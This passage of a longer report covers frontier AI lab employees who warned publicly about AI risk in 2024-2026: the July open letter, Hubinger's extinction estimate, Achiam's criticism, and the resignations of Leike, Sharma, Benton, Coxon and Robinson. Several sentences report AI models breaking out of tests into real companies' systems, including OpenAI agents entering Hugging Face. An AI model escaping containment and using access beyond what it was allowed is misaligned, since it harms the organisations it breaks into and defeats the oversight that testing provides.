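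akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories that evening. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, along with several of its co-founders, and so had Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. So had Nanda, Gao, Carlsmith and Hatfield-Dodds. By early August there were more than 1,300 signatures.

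The letter's cautious wording helped it attract signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the organisers asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't spell out the danger of extinction. People who disagreed on those points could still sign. He thinks the organisers got about as many important signatures as they could for a letter that strong.

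Nanda said when he signed that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". Soares called the letter progress but "softpedaling". He was harshest about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought treated AI as a good thing that only needed slightly more careful handling. He also disliked the first sentence, in which the signatories say AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He wrote that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse wouldn't begin by saying it could greatly improve people's commutes. Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought far fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

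Nanda's prediction about 50 employees concerned a much stronger statement, so the 1,134 signatures don't refute it. But some signatories used the letter as cover for saying more. Seventy had left public comments by that evening. Gao wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to slow down together to survive, and Micah Carroll, who also works at OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban might become urgent. These comments were close to what Bagiński and Buteau had asked for. Writing one must be easier when your own chief scientist has signed the same letter.

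By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff counted at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, which probably explains part of the difference. Its chief executive had also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so employees of those two companies who signed were publicly agreeing with their employers. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of all signatories, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online, but others presumably doubted that their employer's goodwill would last.

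The signatories sought action from Washington and put no pressure on their own executives, unlike the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023. The results have been mixed. Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the letter within a week and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT*, 2026). One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful because they make it easier for officials to justify acting. But the Trump administration kept resisting limits on AI, and in early September it won the G20's support for guidelines that favour lighter regulation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*).

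### Hubinger's estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further than the letter by commenting on his own employer. On 9 September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger wrote on X that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

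The number is Hubinger's personal judgement, and nobody can measure such a risk, but it isn't far from what others in the field have said. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. When they were asked about losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger also said that current models posed little risk. He was worried about what would happen once AI systems helped to build increasingly capable successors.

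Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. After saying that he was writing in a personal capacity, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said they carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe their competitors are less responsible. He also mentioned the recent cases in which models had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. He could do so because the companies had disclosed them.

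Neither man seems to have suffered for speaking publicly, and none of the coverage mentioned any discipline. In a reply quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic defended its safeguards, said it had always been open about the risks, and repeated its support for a lawful way to pace the release of powerful models.

Hubinger hadn't surprised his employer. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) had already explained why he was still very worried about future models even though he thought most current ones were pretty well aligned. He adapted the essay from a document he had written for colleagues about a month earlier, and he thanked Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, two of Anthropic's co-founders, among others for discussion and comments. Nanda and Soares had treated the internal memo and the public statement largely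 as alternatives, but Hubinger wrote the memo first and then published a version of it, which gave colleagues a chance to correct him and little reason to feel ambushed.

His post also suggests that Nanda underestimated how much one more person speaking out can do. Many people had already given similar odds, but newspapers in several countries quoted Hubinger because he still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for the problem he was describing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists current employees' support among the things that set Coxon's warning apart from earlier ones. But the Pentagon rejected the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and some people suspected the companies of advertising their products before selling shares. Employees who own shares will find that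 suspicion hard to dispel.

### Achiam's criticism of OpenAI

Employees more rarely criticise something their own company has done, as Joshua Achiam did. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of a three-person nonprofit called Encode, accused OpenAI of using subpoenas from its legal fight with Elon Musk to intimidate supporters of SB 53 before it became law. Achiam was then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responsible for promoting its stated mission that advanced AI should benefit everyone. According to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025), he responded on X in a personal capacity and began with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes his posts as pushback from inside the company.

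Achiam had objected to the Right to Warn letter sixteen months earlier, saying that staff could speak freely about catastrophe as long as they kept OpenAI's secrets. He revealed none in October, but still thought he might be risking his career. Both statements can be true if OpenAI tolerated talk about catastrophe better than criticism of its lawyers.

OpenAI didn't fire him. By February 2026 it had disbanded his mission alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams. He became "chief futurist" (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). In July he told colleagues he was leaving after nearly nine years. He gave no single reason, according to a WIRED report summarised in AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

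Someone who already distrusts OpenAI could read this as slow retaliation, but four months passed before the reorganisation became public, and companies disband small teams for many reasons. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) counts Achiam's departure among several from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams that year, including those of the heads of ethics and safety systems. Even Achiam may not know whether his posts made a difference, but an employee considering similar posts will still notice that the reorganisation came after his.

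### What companies tolerate

The July letter is weak evidence that frontier AI companies tolerate dissent, because two of them agreed with it. It is better evidence that employees are safer when many of them sign, or perhaps when executives sign too, since no company could punish hundreds of people for signing the same letter as its chief scientist. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, had signed, but so had hundreds of her colleagues, and OpenAI gave a different reason for her dismissal.

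Hubinger had less protection, because he named his employer while it was preparing to sell shares and only a few colleagues joined him. Anthropic didn't fire him, which is evidence that it tolerates such warnings, at least from senior people. But he is hard to replace, and firing him would have seemed to prove Coxon's point. His warning also harmed Anthropic less than it might seem. He blamed a problem that no company has solved, praised his employer's efforts, and described a danger that Anthropic's own executives talk about. Rivals couldn't use it to win customers, because their researchers say much the same.

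A better test would be a junior employee, without the support of famous colleagues, who said publicly that their own company had handled a particular release badly. Achiam came closest, but he was a department head. Other employees may have kept quiet because they expected punishment, so the shortage of punished critics is weak evidence of how companies would treat them if they spoke publicly.

The kind of public speech that employers tolerate is the least useful to the researcher with the unfinished tests. The researcher could probably sign a letter about the pace of AI development, or write that companies in general release models too quickly, without getting into trouble, but neither would delay a release that is ten days away. Saying that nobody has repeated the cyberattack tests would reveal confidential information, and even publicly asking whether the tests were complete would hint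 at the answer.

The letter may help employees who want to be blunter in interviews. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a researcher can now say that the world needs a way to slow AI down, and tell the press office that the company has said so too. Soares's aside that everyone should stop still goes well beyond that. A researcher who wants to say it could ask for permission in writing before the interview, and keep the answer.

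## Resigning and saying why: the departures of 2024 to 2026

An employee who resigns no longer needs the press office's permission to give an interview. The confidentiality agreement still applies, so former employees can usually say what they think but can't publish the documents that convinced them. Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma, Joe Benton, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson all left OpenAI or Anthropic between May 2024 and October 2026 and explained why in public.

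| | Role | What they disclosed | What they gave up | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | A judgement about priorities, and a shortage of computing power | Not public | Anthropic |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | A belief, and a vague judgement about pressure | Not public | Britain, hoping to study poetry |
| Benton, Anthropic, August 2026 | Safety researcher | A belief, and a judgement about the whole industry | Not public | METR, an independent evaluator |
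| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Model-training researcher | A belief, and what colleagues said in private | All his Anthropic equity | Out of the industry |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Head of transparency work on the safety team | A judgement about how OpenAI works | Not public | No new employer reported |

### Beliefs, judgements and facts

When a former employee says that AI could kill everyone, outsiders learn what one more informed person believes. If the person says that the company is careless, outsiders learn something about the company but cannot test the claim. Journalists and regulators can investigate a more specific claim, such as how much computing power a safety team received.

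Leike came closest to disclosing such a fact. He and Ilya Sutskever ran OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to work out, before anyone built AI much smarter than people, how to control it. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. This was a serious commitment because, as Lawfare points out, computing power is OpenAI's main expense.

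On 17 May 2024, the day Vox revealed the exit contracts, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power for crucial research. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, as Fortune (2024) reported. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work soon told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power. When Leike and Sutskever left, the company dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, so OpenAI could no longer keep the promise in its original form.

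OpenAI's promise was public and specific, so Leike could mention a shortage without revealing a secret, and readers could compare his complaint with what the company had said. An employee can't do this if their company has promised only to take safety seriously.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Eleven days later the board set up a safety and security committee that included Altman. He left it in September 2024, when OpenAI made it more independent and gave it the power to delay releases. Leike probably deserves some credit for these changes, but the company was also dealing with the Right to Warn letter and the scandal over its exit contracts.

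Sharma disclosed much less. He wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril", and blamed several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He didn't say who applied the pressure or which decision it had changed. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whether or not rivals did. Outsiders can't tell whether Sharma had that change in mind. Anthropic told reporters that it was grateful for his work and that he hadn't been its head of safety.

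Benton left Anthropic at the end of August and at first said little about why. He had planned to explain eventually, and did so on 11 September because Coxon had resigned that week. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as bad as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Only insiders could know whether he was right about that, but he also asked for changes that would let outsiders judge for themselves. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and how close they were to automating AI research, to report near misses as well as accidents, and to let independent assessors check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

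In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve releases of frontier models, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". He wrote that the failures get bigger as models become more capable.

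He thought new rules wouldn't be enough, because the problem was the company's culture of rushing from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

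OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of its new Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. That would have been a better answer, because it shows that a test result could still stop a release at OpenAI. It doesn't refute Robinson, though, since a careful company would presumably discover such problems well before a planned launch.

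### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics, was the only one of the five who did capabilities work. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he researched pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted in full.

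He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build such AI first. He called this a hubristic gamble that no private company should take on its own authority.

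His most important claim was in his third post. He said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but "express fear privately". Even if he is right about what they believe, their beliefs could be wrong. But his former colleagues could confirm or deny his claim without revealing anything confidential, which they couldn't do with a claim about a test result, and several confirmed it within hours.

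The next day Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he worried a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in overseeing its models. He also thought Anthropic's staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

His first post gives a different impression. Most readers who are told that a company isn't "acting responsibly" will assume that it has broken a rule or hidden a danger. Coxon seems to have meant that taking part in the race is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. That is a reasonable position, and Bengio holds something close to it, but it is an opinion about strategy that anyone could form from public information. Coxon deserves credit for answering the question honestly when a vaguer reply would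 have made his story stronger.

Critics also attacked Coxon's experience. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months, but according to some reports he joined only in July. Either way, he knew far less about Anthropic than Benton or Sharma did, and the phrase "three years" in his first post could mislead a quick reader. But Bremmer left out Coxon's years at OpenAI. Coxon was also describing what researchers at both companies say to each other, which a new colleague can learn in a few months.

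Another complaint, and the main one in Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), was that he didn't say what anyone should do. This is only partly fair, because in his sixth post he supported agreements between American companies to pace their work, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He didn't explain how a government would enforce such a ban or get China to join it, but few people could explain that in seven posts.

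Some people who repeated Coxon's warning overstated it. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that Coxon wrote "could", and that his date easily becomes a deadline when others repeat it. Davila Montenegro adds that forecasting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from forecasting that companies will deploy them, that these abilities will defeat every safeguard and that everyone will die. Each step needs its own argument, and neither Coxon nor the colleagues who agreed with him on X gave any of these arguments.

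### What leaving cost them

Coxon is the only one of the five who is publicly known to have made a financial sacrifice. He told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their equity vests, and he left two months short of that. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Nobody has reported how much the equity was worth. If, hypothetically, his grant was $4 million and vested evenly over four years, two more months of work would have secured $500,000.

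His warning was harder to dismiss as advertising for Anthropic's coming share sale because he would not have gained from a higher share price. If he had waited two months, he would have owned shares shortly before the company listed, and his critics would have pointed that out.

He did keep his equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised at least as harshly as Anthropic. Those shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, because they would lose value if his warning led to a ban on improving models. He probably wasn't trying to profit by driving customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, since he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

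Robinson's case shows why people keep asking the question. Under the common four-year schedule, someone who leaves after three and a half years has vested 87.5% of the original grant, and OpenAI had been buying back shares. 凤凰网 quotes a reader who joked that people find their moral compass after they get rich. It also quotes readers who wanted a rule requiring anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold.

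Disclosure is a good idea, and Coxon showed that it takes one sentence. But the joke is partly wrong about the incentives, since anyone who still holds shares loses money if the warning succeeds. Wealth explains why some people speak up only after several years, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Why Coxon's posts spread

Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Coxon's first post passed 100 million within a day or so and had reached 169 million by 13 September. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who saw it was much lower, and many of them did not read the posts that followed. On 10 September, when the first post had more than 115 million views, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) showed 24.1 million for the third, which contained his main claim.

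Seniority can't explain the difference. Leike had led a large part of OpenAI's safety research, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger, while few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) credits the people who still worked at the companies. After earlier resignations, colleagues had mostly stayed silent. This time Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said that Coxon was right, and others followed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff there said companies should slow down. The timestamps encoded in X's post IDs show that Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, early enough to have influenced most of the views.

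But the confirmations were less independent than they looked. Hubinger and Samuel Marks both lead safety teams at Anthropic, and Hubinger had been Benton's manager. Lichtenberg counts Benton among the current employees who backed Coxon, but Benton had left about two weeks earlier. Pachocki's remark was also much milder than Hubinger's.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public mood. Polls in February and March 2026 had found majorities against new data centres for the first time. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. People who already resented the industry over their electricity bills may have been more willing to believe that it was endangering their lives.

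That probably helped, but it can't have been enough on its own. Benton announced his departure from the same company on 2 September, when the public was in the same mood, but it drew so little notice that a business magazine still described him as working there eight days later. He had said little about his reasons at that point, which suggests that the message mattered too. Coxon's first post was short, accused two famous companies by name and required no technical knowledge to understand. The Wall Street Journal also had an interview ready and published it 18 minutes before the thread. Some critics took this as evidence of a coordinated campaign, but paddo reasonably replies that anyone leaving with a message would arrange some press coverage.

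Luck may account for much of the rest. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. Some could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same songs became hits in some groups and failed in others, although the best ones rarely did very badly. Posts on X spread in a similar way, so a small early advantage can become a very large one. Lichtenberg describes a related idea, the availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so view counts can't show whether a warning is true.

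The public mood and the staff confirmations probably made a large response possible, but whether it reached 20 million views or 169 million depended on chance. Of these factors, the confirmations are the easiest for future whistleblowers to influence. They could make a claim that their colleagues can safely confirm, and find out beforehand whether any will.

### What had changed by December

Lichtenberg reports that politicians responded within about two days: the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had started drafting it before Coxon resigned.

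None of this had produced a federal law by the end of November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that states had led AI regulation, but demands for new federal restrictions were growing and the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027 were not results either, because both states had passed them before September. Neither British proposal is known to have become law.

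The companies changed more than the laws did. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he still rejected a halt to training, while Coxon had said a temporary one might be necessary.

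In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei described what Anthropic had done, as Lotz reports:

- It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.
- It would try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making later models more capable.
- It was giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

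He also proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He wanted it to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

These are real changes, and a six-week delay is long for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. It's much less clear that Coxon caused them. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no security incident had prompted it. Pressure had also been building all summer. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report on the resignation, quotes Anthropic's existing promise to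 "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Earlier pauses hadn't lasted long. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Anthropic can shorten or abandon all three of its new practices at any time, since no law requires them.

The most one can reasonably claim is that Coxon made it harder for executives to say nothing. Amodei could have written his first essay without him, and parts of it may already have been drafted. But a chief executive about to publish something more cautious would have had to reconsider once his head of alignment science had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%. If Anthropic's next model is late because of that, Coxon had a larger effect in one evening than most safety researchers have in a year, but if the delay was already planned, he mostly affected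 news coverage.

### What former employees did next

A resignation gets attention for a week or two. Some of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 had more influence later, when they could answer questions or work on one problem for a long time.

In September 2024, William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This disclosure was far more specific than anything in the five resignation statements, and it concerned a danger that Congress understands. A hearing suits one like it better than a social media post, because legislators can ask follow-up questions and demand documents from the company.

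Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract, also wrote to California's governor and legislators in August 2024 to support SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers. The governor vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that protects some whistleblowers. Kokotajlo also published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control, which Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read. Kokotajlo needed only public information to write it, although his time at OpenAI surely helped him find readers.

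Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file their court brief in April 2025, years after some of them had left. A judge will consider an argument about what a company promised its staff even if it gets no attention on social media. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 as it disbanded his team, which worked on readiness for advanced AI. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

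None of these people stopped a release, as far as anyone knows, but they helped create the laws, audits and expectations that the next employee with a serious concern can use. An employee thinking of leaving should consider what they could do in the two years after they leave, as well as what they would write on their last day.

### Whether resignations leave companies less careful

The usual objection to resigning is that the careful people leave and the careless ones remain. OpenAI in 2024 is the best example. Leike and Sutskever left, and later so did John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over the alignment work. Fortune (2024) lists seven other departures that year among the researchers who worked on keeping future AI from causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of these researchers at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. OpenAI dissolved the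 Superalignment team in May 2024, the readiness team that October and the mission alignment team by February 2026.

Later events at OpenAI fit the objection. In 2025 the company overruled testers who had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the researchers said they were leaving because the company had already become less careful. If they were right, that change would have caused both the departures and the later failures, and much the same failures might have happened even if they had stayed. Leike had one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry and a public promise of computing power, but by his account he still couldn't get enough of it.

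Anthropic is a rough comparison. It kept most of its safety researchers and gained several of OpenAI's, including Leike and Schulman, though Schulman soon left. Yet in February 2026 it gave up its promise to pause even if other companies didn't. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but a company can evidently weaken its commitments even when many of its staff are worried.

Who leaves also matters. Coxon trained models, so his departure slightly slowed the work he considered dangerous without removing anyone from the safety teams. It also made the people who stayed more outspoken, at least for a few weeks. Hubinger, Marks and others publicly said things that most of them had kept to internal discussions or cautious essays. Neither Leike nor Coxon told colleagues to leave too. Leike ended his posts by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the company's culture,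 according to a second article in Fortune (2024), and Coxon asked researchers to "call for different conditions". Bengio later went much further and appealed to safety staff to leave.

The objection is strongest in Robinson's case. If his successor writes OpenAI's safety reports less carefully than he did, readers of the next twelve reports will learn less and may not notice. Sharma's departure could do similar harm, and his letter told outsiders so little that it's hard to see what they gained from his leaving.

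Benton's move avoids most of the problem, because he will keep examining AI companies at METR. He argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that showing that independent checks are possible would give companies better incentives. He will be freer to publish bad news than he was at Anthropic. But METR can test unreleased models only if the companies give it access, and the employee-like access that Anthropic now offers evaluators is also voluntary.
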